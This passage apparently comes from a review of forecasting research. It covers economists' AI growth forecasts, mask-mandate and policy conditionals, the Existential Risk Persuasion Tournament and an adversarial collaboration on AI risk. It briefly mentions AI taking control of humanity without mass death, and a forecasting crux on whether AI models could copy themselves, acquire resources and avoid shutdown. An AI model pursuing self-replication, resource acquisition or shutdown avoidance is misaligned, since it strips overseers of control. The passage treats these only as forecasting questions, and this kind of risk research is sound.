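They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters, called Alex and Beth here. Alex gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Beth gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Even if they knew the scenario, each would be somewhat uncertain about growth, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points under rapid progress and 0.6 otherwise.

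Averaging their probabilities gives a 25% chance of rapid progress. The pooled growth forecast is 7.6% with rapid progress and 2.24% without it. The 7.6% figure is closer to Alex's forecast than to Beth's because Alex thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as Beth does.

We can isolate their disagreement about AI by giving both forecasters these pooled growth figures while keeping each forecaster's own probabilities. Alex would then expect growth of 0.4 × 7.6% + 0.6 × 2.24% ≈ 4.4%, and Beth would expect about 2.8%. The variance between these forecasts is 0.65, or 11% of the total variance of 6.05. We can isolate their disagreement about economics by comparing their growth forecasts within each scenario. These differ by 2 percentage points with rapid progress and 0.4 points without it, which contributes a variance of 0.19, or 3% of the total. The rest of the variance comes from each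 forecaster's own uncertainty. Alex and Beth therefore disagree mainly about AI, as Cunningham would expect.

The real economists showed the opposite pattern.

| Source of variance | Alex and Beth | Economists, GDP growth 2025–2029 | Economists, labour force participation 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 3% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
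| Each person's uncertainty about the scenario | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |

In forecasts of growth for 2025–2029, disagreement about effects contributed about 50 times as much variance as disagreement about AI progress. Karger and colleagues found the same pattern for every group and every outcome they analysed. Uncertainty contributed much more variance than either kind of disagreement, so most of the variance would have remained even if all the economists had held the same views.

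Economists disagreed about how likely rapid AI progress is, despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave it a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. These differences have little effect on growth forecasts because economists expected rapid progress to raise growth by only about 1 percentage point. Raising its probability from 7% to 20% therefore raises expected growth by only 0.13 points. If economists came to expect 10% growth in the rapid scenario, the same change in probability would add about one point.

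This may explain part of the conflict with Cunningham, who compared forecasts that include some of the most extreme in the literature. People who expect very capable AI to transform the economy have much more reason to argue about whether it will arrive. Cunningham (2026) writes in *Taking AGI Literally* that if computers could do everything humans can, "things would go bananas". Most of the surveyed economists expected less dramatic effects from the rapid scenario, though AI in that scenario still can't do everything humans can.

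Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have read the scenarios differently. Each scenario combines research, software, creative work and robotics, and participants chose the best overall match. Two economists could both assume rapid progress, but one might imagine excellent software with clumsy robots and the other capable robots as well. If the second forecast faster growth, the calculation would count this as a disagreement about economics, although they actually disagree about AI. The same would happen if one economist imagined AI that barely met the description of rapid progress and another imagined AI far beyond it. The researchers think such differences had a limited effect. In the rationales, people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, expecting faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

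The method also had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios, because participants gave a full range of outcomes only for the rapid scenario and the unconditional forecast. It therefore counts disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate as disagreement about effects. But the economists' median growth forecasts for those two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that combining the scenarios accounts for one or two of the 16.1 percentage points, too little to reverse the result.

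The 2050 results have a bigger problem, because the scenarios specify what AI can do at the end of 2030 but not how it develops over the next 20 years. One economist expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's capabilities by 2050 in every case. Another might expect progress to stall, so some of the 39.7% for labour force participation must reflect different views about AI progress after 2030.

Two simpler comparisons support the researchers' conclusion for the near term. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability forecast 3.3% growth in that scenario, while the others forecast 3.5%, so those who expected faster progress did not also expect it to have larger short-run effects. In February 2026, the median economist on LEAP gave rapid progress a 20% chance, double the figure in this survey, but the median unconditional growth forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.5% in both.

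The decomposition shows where economists disagree but not why. An economist who admires AI could forecast faster growth in every scenario, and the resulting variance would look the same as variance from a purely factual disagreement. Some evidence suggests that general optimism isn't the explanation. Economists who forecast growth of at least 5% in the rapid scenario also expected only 46.6% of people to be in the labour force by 2050, compared with 58.0% among the rest. Economists who were only expressing enthusiasm for AI would be more likely to predict both fast growth and plentiful work. But the first group had only 15 economists, and some of them may welcome a future with less work.

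### Conditional forecasts and causal effects

Economists expected growth of 2.0% with slow AI progress and 3.3% with rapid progress, but AI might not cause the whole difference. A booming economy could cause rapid AI progress as well as result from it, because companies can afford more computer chips during a boom. Karger and colleagues warn that worlds with fast and slow progress probably differ in other ways too.

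Even so, the researchers use such a difference to estimate that rapid AI progress would eliminate about 10 million jobs by 2050. The median economist expected labour force participation of 59.2% in the slow scenario and 55.0% in the rapid one. Applied to about 270 million people, the gap of 4.2 percentage points comes to 11 million, which the researchers round down. The gap is a reasonable summary of what economists expect in the two scenarios, but it measures AI's effect only if the scenarios differ in nothing besides AI progress.

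Confusing the two is more dangerous when the condition is a policy. In their pandemic study, Karger and colleagues had forecasters assume that each policy took effect immediately, because governments are more likely to require masks when deaths are high. To see how much this wording can matter, suppose a pandemic is equally likely to be severe or mild, and a mask mandate would prevent 10% of deaths in either case.

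| | Severe pandemic | Mild pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths without a mandate | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Deaths with a mandate | 360,000 | 180,000 |
| Chance that the government imposes one | 80% | 20% |

If a forecaster learns that the government has imposed a mandate, their probability that the pandemic is severe rises from 50% to 80%. Their forecast of deaths given a mandate is therefore 0.8 × 360,000 + 0.2 × 180,000 = 324,000. By the same reasoning, their forecast given no mandate is 240,000. A reader who subtracted one from the other would conclude that masks cause 84,000 deaths, even though the forecaster believes that masks save lives and has answered both questions correctly.

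If the forecaster instead assumes an immediate mandate with everything else unchanged, the mandate is not evidence of how severe the pandemic is, so both possibilities remain 50% likely. The forecaster predicts 270,000 deaths with an immediate mandate and 300,000 without one, and therefore thinks the mandate would save 30,000 lives.

The estimated effect of a policy also depends on which forecast it is compared with. Karger and colleagues compare the forecast for an immediate policy with an unconditional forecast, which allows for the chance that the government will adopt the policy. In this example, the unconditional forecast would be 282,000 deaths, so the mandate would appear to save only 12,000 lives. The researchers point out this limitation and suggest adding a question that assumes the policy does not take effect immediately. They also explain that a delayed mandate would be harder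 to assess. If it began in a year, forecasters would first have to predict the state of the pandemic at that time.

The wording works only if forecasters follow it. Some may find it hard to imagine a government suddenly adopting a policy for no reason, and may start wondering what else must have changed. Nobody can check their estimates directly, because we can only observe what happens with the policy or what happens without it, not both.

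The researchers took similar precautions with the economic survey's policy questions. Participants forecast growth and labour force participation if the United States adopted none of six policies by the end of 2026, and then if it adopted exactly one of them. The first forecast provides a cleaner baseline than an unconditional forecast would. The researchers also told participants to ignore the political or other conditions that might lead to a policy's adoption.

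### Predicted policy effects and support

The survey asked about six policies. Retraining support would give workers up to $25,000 a year for courses. Modernised unemployment insurance would pay people who lost jobs in industries at high risk of automation 75% of their previous salary for up to 18 months. A "Manhattan Project for AI" would spend about $120 billion a year on research and infrastructure to speed up AI development. A universal basic income would pay every adult citizen $1,000 a month. A compute tax would charge large AI users for electricity, and a job guarantee would offer any adult a job paying at least $15 an hour.

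After forecasting each policy's effects, participants said whether the government should implement it, answering "Yes, with at most minor alterations", "No" or "Unsure". The table gives the economists' median predictions for 2030, in percentage points and without assuming any AI scenario. It also gives the share of economists and of the public who answered yes.

| Policy | Effect on annual GDP growth | Effect on labour force participation | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
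|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining support | +0.1 | +0.5 | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Modernised unemployment insurance | 0 | 0 | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| Manhattan Project for AI | +0.3 | 0 | 55.8% | 44.6% |
| Universal basic income | 0 | −2.0 | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Compute tax | 0 | 0 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Job guarantee | 0 | +1.0 | 13.7% | 57.1% |

Economists' forecasts did not just repeat their policy preferences. Economists expected the job guarantee to raise labour force participation more than any other policy, but it had the least support. They expected modernised unemployment insurance to affect neither participation nor growth, but most supported it.

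That prediction would have been hard to defend, however, because a government that offers everyone a job will almost certainly draw some people into work. Preferences can influence a forecast more when the answer is less obvious. Whether a job guarantee would slow growth is a harder question, and the economists' opposition might have influenced their answers to it.

The gap between predicted effects and support does not measure values alone, because support also depends on factual beliefs about effects that the researchers did not ask people to forecast. In their rationales, some economists predicted that guaranteed jobs would be unproductive and would draw workers away from better ones. Some regarded unemployment insurance as a way to stabilise incomes after job losses. Two economists who care mainly about poor families could both expect a job guarantee to raise participation by one percentage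 point and have no effect on growth. They would still disagree about the policy if one thought the work would teach useful skills and the other thought it would trap people in pointless jobs.

The answers are also harder to interpret because each policy came with a way of paying for it. The basic income required a 15% tax on all goods and services, so an economist who opposed it might support the same payments with a different tax.

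Comparing economists with the public runs into the same difficulty. The median forecast in both groups was that the compute tax would change neither growth nor participation, but 55.2% of the public supported it and only 30.5% of economists did. Some economists worried that companies would build their data centres abroad, while the plan also promised to send the revenue to consumers as cheques. The gap in support could therefore reflect different values, if the public cared more about the cheques, or different beliefs, if it was less aware of the risk.

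The medians also don't show how opinions vary within a group. A median of zero could mean that everyone expects no effect, or that some people expect a benefit and others expect harm. In the second case, if the people who expect a benefit also support the policy, part of the disagreement is factual.

Researchers could isolate values better by telling respondents which effects to assume. For example, they could ask whether respondents would support a job guarantee that raised labor force participation by 1 percentage point, left growth unchanged, cut poverty by a stated amount and cost a stated sum. Differences in the answers would then be more likely to reflect different values. Respondents could still make different assumptions about effects the question left out, but specifying more effects would leave less room for this.

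Participants also gave the probability that the United States would adopt each policy, or a similar one, by the end of 2026. The public's median probability was higher than the economists' for all six policies. For the job guarantee, which the public liked far more, the medians were 10% for the public and 0.8% for economists. Wishful thinking could explain that gap, but the public also gave a higher probability to modernised unemployment insurance (15% compared with 10%), which the two groups supported about equally. These forecasts can soon be checked, unlike the estimates of what each policy would do.

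## A tournament with scored forecasts of AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute combined several of these methods in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It asked experts and superforecasters for the probability of precisely defined catastrophes, paid them for accuracy where it could, and had them debate their answers. Participants forecast nuclear war, pandemics and natural disasters as well as AI, so readers can check whether the experts gave high probabilities to every danger or only to some.

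### Participants, stages and payments

The tournament had 169 participants, almost certainly 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risks with the institute, gives these figures. Rose Hadshar, who did the same for AI, reverses them, but she also reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, more than her total of 80. About 30 of the experts answered as specialists in AI.

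The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for people who had studied existential risk, formally or informally, and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team. In the last stage, the merged teams saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Matt Clancy, who used the results in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), counts 59 questions. Everyone had to answer the existential risk questions and a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions on subjects such as the cost of training an AI system.

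The method of payment depended on the date in the question. The organisers set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 to reward accurate short-run forecasts under a proper scoring rule. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting other forecasters' answers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that on each long-run question about existential risk, participants gave their own probability and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would each say, but earned money only for the two predictions.

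No payment therefore depended on the participants' own probabilities for 2100, which are the figures the institute mainly reports, so anyone who wanted to publish an alarming or reassuring figure could do so without losing money. Hadshar describes the tournament's forecasts as incentivised, and having to predict skilled forecasters' answers may have made people think harder. The arrangement has one advantage over the earlier pandemic study, in which forecasters could earn more by reporting a number they didn't believe. Tournament participants could give their honest opinion in one answer and their guess about the panel in another.

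The institute also paid cash prizes for persuasion and let teammates vote on who had written the most useful comments and explanations. Earlier that year, Karger and colleagues had proposed rewarding explanations that made readers more accurate. Votes are quicker to collect, but teammates who already agree may vote for arguments that confirm their views.

### What counted as catastrophe or extinction

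The organisers defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and AI extinction as AI killing everyone or reducing the world's population below 5,000. The median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and the chance of extinction at 0.38%. The AI experts' medians were 12% and 3%.

The threshold for extinction is very high. If AI killed 99.99% of 8 billion people, 800,000 would survive, and the event would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction. When teams debated this point, one noted that isolated indigenous peoples number about ten thousand, and others argued that an AI would have no reason to hunt down villagers on remote islands. These are good reasons to give extinction a low probability, but they have little bearing on whether AI could defeat the rest of humanity.

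Neither definition covers a permanent loss of human control without mass death, or a dictatorship that AI has made impossible to overthrow. A forecaster who thinks such a future has a 20% chance and one who thinks it impossible could both answer 0.38%. The definitions also exclude a slow population decline over several generations due to low birth rates.

These omissions complicate comparisons with other estimates. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at about 10%. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes futures that the tournament left out. The experts' 3% could therefore be lower because they were less worried than Ord, or because they were equally worried but forecasting a narrower set of events.

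Karger used precise definitions because he thought people who start from different ones can hardly have a useful disagreement. A later study by the institute shows why the missing futures were hard to include. Josh Rosenberg recalls in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that the team first wanted a definition close to Ord's, but after interviews with experts it could not find satisfactory resolution criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or for the destruction of humanity's potential.

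### How far apart the groups were

The size of the disagreement varied with the subject. The table compares median forecasts for 2100. For particular risks, "experts" means specialists in that subject, and for extinction from any cause it means all the experts.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
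| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | about 0.004% | 0.004% | about 1 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| World economy grows more than 15% in a year | 2–3% | 25% | about 10 |

Karger draws attention to the agreement about natural causes, which suggests that experts don't simply handle small probabilities worse than superforecasters do. The agreement also counts against one way that values might have affected the results. If experts thought missing a catastrophe was eight times as bad as raising a false alarm, they would report a belief of 0.38% as about 3%, which matches the gap on AI extinction. The same weight would turn 0.004% into about 0.03% for natural causes, but the experts did not report that. They might still have applied a heavier weight to AI and nuclear weapons than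 to asteroids. The danger from asteroids is also harder to exaggerate, because scientists can estimate it from past impacts.

The economic growth question is better evidence on whether values affected the forecasts, because it does not describe a disaster. AI experts gave very rapid growth about ten times the probability that superforecasters did, a larger ratio than for extinction. Someone who inflated extinction risk to warn the public, or out of fear of underestimating it, would have much less reason to inflate a growth forecast, so the two groups seem to have held different beliefs about what advanced AI would do. Those beliefs could still have come from a one-sided search for evidence, since a person who mostly reads predictions of radical change may come to expect both extinction and an economic boom.

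The groups were closer on what AI would be able to do. The organisers defined an advanced AI system by a long list of abilities. Experts expected one by 2046, and superforecasters by 2060. Experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. The economists in the later survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues also disagreed more about AI's effects than about its progress.

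A survey after the tournament tested whether timing explained the gap. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply do any human job, had arisen by 2070. Hadshar compares the answers with the respondents' earlier forecasts.

| Median probability of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
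| Assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Assuming the world economy had grown more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 1% | 3% |

Experts' estimates were about nine times as high as superforecasters' with no assumption about AGI and six times as high when both groups assumed it, so different views on timing explain little of the gap. It is less clear whether assuming AGI raised anyone's estimate. The follow-up question asked about human extinction without specifying that AI had to cause it, so some participants may have counted more causes. In the main tournament, which didn't assume AGI, the median estimates for extinction from any cause were also 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts.

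When forecasters assumed rapid growth, the ratio between the groups' forecasts fell to three. This would make sense if the groups mainly disagreed about how thoroughly AI would transform the economy, but only 23 AI experts answered, too few for a firm conclusion.

The format of the questions may also have affected the numbers. In a public survey that accompanied this tournament, including examples of rare events cut people's estimates nearly a millionfold. When the institute repeated the survey without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list, perhaps meaning only "very unlikely". As of 2024, Karger's team had not tried this on experts or superforecasters. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had well-considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

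### Probabilities and priorities

Before and after the tournament, the institute also asked participants how they would divide resources among different risks. The resources were an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that after the tournament, superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share of the $50 billion and AI the second largest.

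Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% compared with 2.13%), so their priorities did not simply follow their probabilities of catastrophe. They may have thought that work on AI risk was short of money and researchers, which is a factual belief. They may also have cared more about extinction than about other catastrophes, and they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

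A calculation shows how much this value judgment could matter. Take someone who holds the median superforecaster's view on every question, and who considers extinction V times as bad as a catastrophe that leaves survivors. The probability of a catastrophe includes extinction, so the two have to be separated. The expected loss from nuclear war is

(4 − 0.074) + 0.074V

and the expected loss from AI is

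(2.13 − 0.38) + 0.38V

The two dangers are equal when V is about 7. Two people who give exactly the same probabilities could therefore disagree, since one who thinks extinction is 20 times as bad would see AI as the greater danger and one who thinks it is three times as bad would see nuclear war as greater. Because the tournament's forecasts are neutral, readers can do this calculation with their own V.

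### Why few people changed their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Forecasts of human extinction caused by AI were a partial exception. The superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% when they first forecast alone to 0.38% at the end, and the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%. This cut the gap by about half in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

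Karger puts little weight on this change. Its statistical significance depends on treating the forecasts as independent, but teammates had been talking to one another for months. News about AI may also have affected the experts.

Another problem is dropouts, since one reader of the announcement noted that 51% of experts left before the end, compared with 19% of superforecasters. If five experts start at 1%, 2%, 6%, 10% and 20% and the two most worried leave, the median falls from 6% to 2% without anyone changing their mind. Karger considers dropouts a serious problem for measuring changes of belief but not for the overall results, because the people who left would probably not have changed their forecasts much.

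Karger and colleagues suggest that the stalemate arose because people look for confirming evidence when nobody will soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that the participants most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future.

Karger's more innocent explanation, that people honestly disagree about long-run trends, would produce the same pattern. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to economic growth this year. One forecaster expects the contribution to stay the same, and another expects it to double every three years. Their forecasts will differ by only 0.1 points in three years, but by about 25 points in 24 years. Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found little difference between their median short-run forecasts, as both explanations predict.

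Researchers could separate the effect of missing feedback from honest differences about long-run trends by changing the feedback while keeping the date in the question fixed. For example, they could tell a random half of participants that a panel would publicly review their reasoning about 2100 within a year. If worried participants in that half gave less extreme forecasts than worried participants in the other half, the lack of feedback would be part of the cause, because honest views about long-run trends should not depend on who will read the answer.

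The most worried participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk, but this is weak evidence of bias too. People can reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, as the Bayesian truth serum assumes. Someone who has studied the arguments and settled on a 20% risk might expect other well-informed people to find those arguments fairly convincing. The overestimate is harder to excuse if it persisted after months of discussion with people who disagreed.

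Recruitment may explain why the groups differed in the first place. About 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters said they had attended a meetup of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long treated AI as a major threat. The recruitment notice appeared on the movement's online forum and presented the tournament as a way to help future generations, which would have appealed to people who care strongly about preventing catastrophe. However, attending a meetup does not show that someone's values influenced their forecasts, since people may join the movement because they already think the risks are high.

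Karger acknowledges that the experts were a convenience sample and do not represent any well-defined group. Recruiting unusual experts could explain their high median, but it does not by itself explain why debate had so little effect on either side.

The debate itself may have been poor. Karger recalls an expert who based a forecast on Ord's book and a superforecaster who dismissed the book as one philosopher's opinion. Such exchanges were unproductive because neither person had named a fact that might change the other's mind. Discussions went better when someone pointed out a specific consideration the other had overlooked. In comments on the announcement, one participant remembered waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. Experts and superforecasters had each spent a stage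 working only within their own group before they met, which gave each group time to settle on a position.

Karger now thinks the organisers should have asked fewer questions and guided the arguments more closely. The institute did both in its 2023 follow-up debate about AI.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring also produced a measure of skill called intersubjective accuracy, which is how well a person predicts other participants' forecasts. Participants who scored well on it tended to give lower probabilities for catastrophe and extinction from every source. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among all superforecasters and 0.088% among the best-scoring fifth. For AI catastrophe, the median was 12% among all experts and 3% among the best-scoring fifth.

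If people who understand others' views also have better judgment, their lower estimates deserve extra weight. Hadshar cites some evidence that intersubjective accuracy correlates with accuracy on short-run questions, but nobody knows whether this extends to forecasts about 2100. Superforecasters did better than experts on this measure only because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts for years, so their advantage may come from familiarity with one another's thinking.

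The measure could also reward people for holding common opinions. Suppose the median forecast is 2%. A participant who believes 2% and assumes that others agree will predict it exactly. One who believes 20% may realise that others are less worried, guess 8%, and still be wrong by 6 points. The second participant scores worse for having an unusual view, whether or not it is correct. If most of the panel believed 20%, worried participants would tend to score better.

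This may help explain why the best-scoring experts were closer to the superforecasters than other experts were. It does not explain why the best-scoring superforecasters gave AI extinction a much lower probability than their group as a whole did. If they had assumed that everyone shared their view, their predictions of other participants' forecasts would have been too low. Their good scores suggest that at least some of them understood that others were more worried.

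Knowing exactly what other people think does not show that a forecaster has kept their values out of their own forecast. For example, a campaigner can know a panel's views perfectly and still publish a higher probability to change the panel's mind.

### Checking the short-run forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a comparison group of educated members of the public.

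Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities the groups assigned to the results of four tests.

| Test of AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
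| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did, but they still underestimated AI progress. This is some evidence that concern about AI did not lead them to exaggerate in their short-run forecasts. They could still have exaggerated the dangers, since someone can predict how fast AI will improve and still misjudge its effects on people.

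Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. Wishful thinking could explain these errors, since most participants presumably wanted the technologies to succeed. A general belief that technology moves quickly would also explain why experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, although their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' only on AI.

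Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

The institute also checked whether participants who were more accurate on short-run questions had given higher or lower forecasts of long-term risks. The correlations for the various risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These results therefore give readers little reason to prefer either the high or the low estimates for 2100.

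The check could have missed a weak relationship. With 169 people, a correlation smaller than about 0.15 is hard to distinguish from zero, and scores based on 38 questions depend a good deal on luck. So the result does not contradict the finding about intersubjective accuracy. If people who predict others well are somewhat better at short-run forecasting (a correlation of 0.3) and somewhat less worried (−0.3), those two links alone would produce a correlation of only −0.09 between short-run accuracy and worry, which is too weak for the check to detect reliably.

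More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favor the experts' forecast by a factor of nine, but a no would barely distinguish the groups, because both gave it more than 90%. Even a yes would mainly test their beliefs about AI progress, on which they were already fairly close, and would leave open whether AGI is likely to kill anyone.

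## An adversarial collaboration between people worried and unworried about AI

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and asked them to work out why. Experts and superforecasters had still disagreed widely at the end of the 2022 tournament. This time the organisers focused on AI, moderated the discussion and asked participants to look for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

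### Participants and procedure

Half of the participants, nine superforecasters and two subject experts, were sceptical about AI risk. Each had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The "concerned" half were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. The organisers recruited this group first through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then through a wider search.

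The organisers chose people who disagreed, so the size of the gap is not evidence of how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary similarly argued that an argument may still be good if it fails to convince people chosen for their confident disagreement, and that failing to convince randomly chosen superforecasters would be stronger evidence against it.

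The project lasted eight weeks, during which the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. The organisers paid by the hour, so nobody earned more by giving a particular probability. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. They also debated on an online forum. The sceptics had extra reading on the case for concern, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts. The study was therefore a better test of whether hearing more from the other side would change sceptics' minds than of whether it would change concerned participants' minds.

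Participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse meant that the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, or the population stayed below 1 million, for at least a million years. One sceptic cut a forecast from 0.3% to 0.2% after realising such a small economy would mean at least 85% of people dying.

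### Changes in the forecasts

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell, so as a group they did not clearly move in either direction. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but the debate was not the main reason. Three of the six said that politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. One of these three lowered their forecast from 60% to 30%.

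Another concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after deciding that AI might take control without killing everyone, at least at first. A takeover with many survivors does not count as a catastrophe under the study's definition, so the forecast could fall without the participant becoming less worried.

Some sceptics reported numbers they did not quite believe, for reasons that had little to do with values. One admitted to "hedging up", partly because they disliked forecasting 0%, even though working through the question step by step had given a figure about a hundredth as large. Another doubled their forecast because most other people's were higher.

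Misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap either. When the organisers asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, each group's summary of the other's arguments mostly matched what the other group had written. However, a commenter on the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account left out one notable argument from the concerned group, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right.

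The sceptics were also much more likely to list the argument that people should be cautious about extreme dangers, even improbable ones. That argument supports acting on a small probability without giving any reason to think the probability is large. So some sceptics may have thought part of the case for concern was about values, when concerned participants were mainly making claims about what AI would do.

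Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of those scholars had new data to consider because they had run studies with their opponents. Participants in the AI project had mostly arguments and one another's forecasts, so they had less reason to change their minds.

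### How the organisers scored a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions to be forecast in about ten minutes each and four in about an hour each. All but one concerned events by 2030. For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did. The organisers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

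Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25%. The participant thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening and would reduce the risk to 6.2%. For the overall risk to be 25%, the risk without the event must be

(25% − 0.2 × 6.2%) / 0.8 = 29.7%

The first score, called value of information, measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. If p is the current probability of catastrophe and q is the probability after learning the answer, the size of the change is

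D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This formula uses logarithms so that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than a move from 15% to 18%. In the example, D is 0.123 if the event happens and 0.0057 if it doesn't. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.0057 ≈ 0.029

For this participant, a question that settled whether AI will cause a catastrophe would get the maximum possible score, 0.562. The crux therefore scores about 5% of the maximum. This was typical of the concerned group, whose median participant's best crux scored 5.3% of the maximum, compared with 9.5% for the sceptics.

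The second score, value of discrimination, measures how much closer two people can expect their forecasts to be once they know the answer. The best crux by this measure was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The table shows the forecasts of the median pair, named Blake and Yael in the study.

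| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current risk of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of the METR finding | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Risk if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's two probabilities for the METR finding into one of about 22% by taking the geometric mean of their odds. With that probability, they expect the gap to shrink from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by 5.35%, a percentage that comes from the logarithmic scale. A simple weighted average of the two possible gaps is 21.7 points, so the best shared crux would close about one point of the gap by either method.

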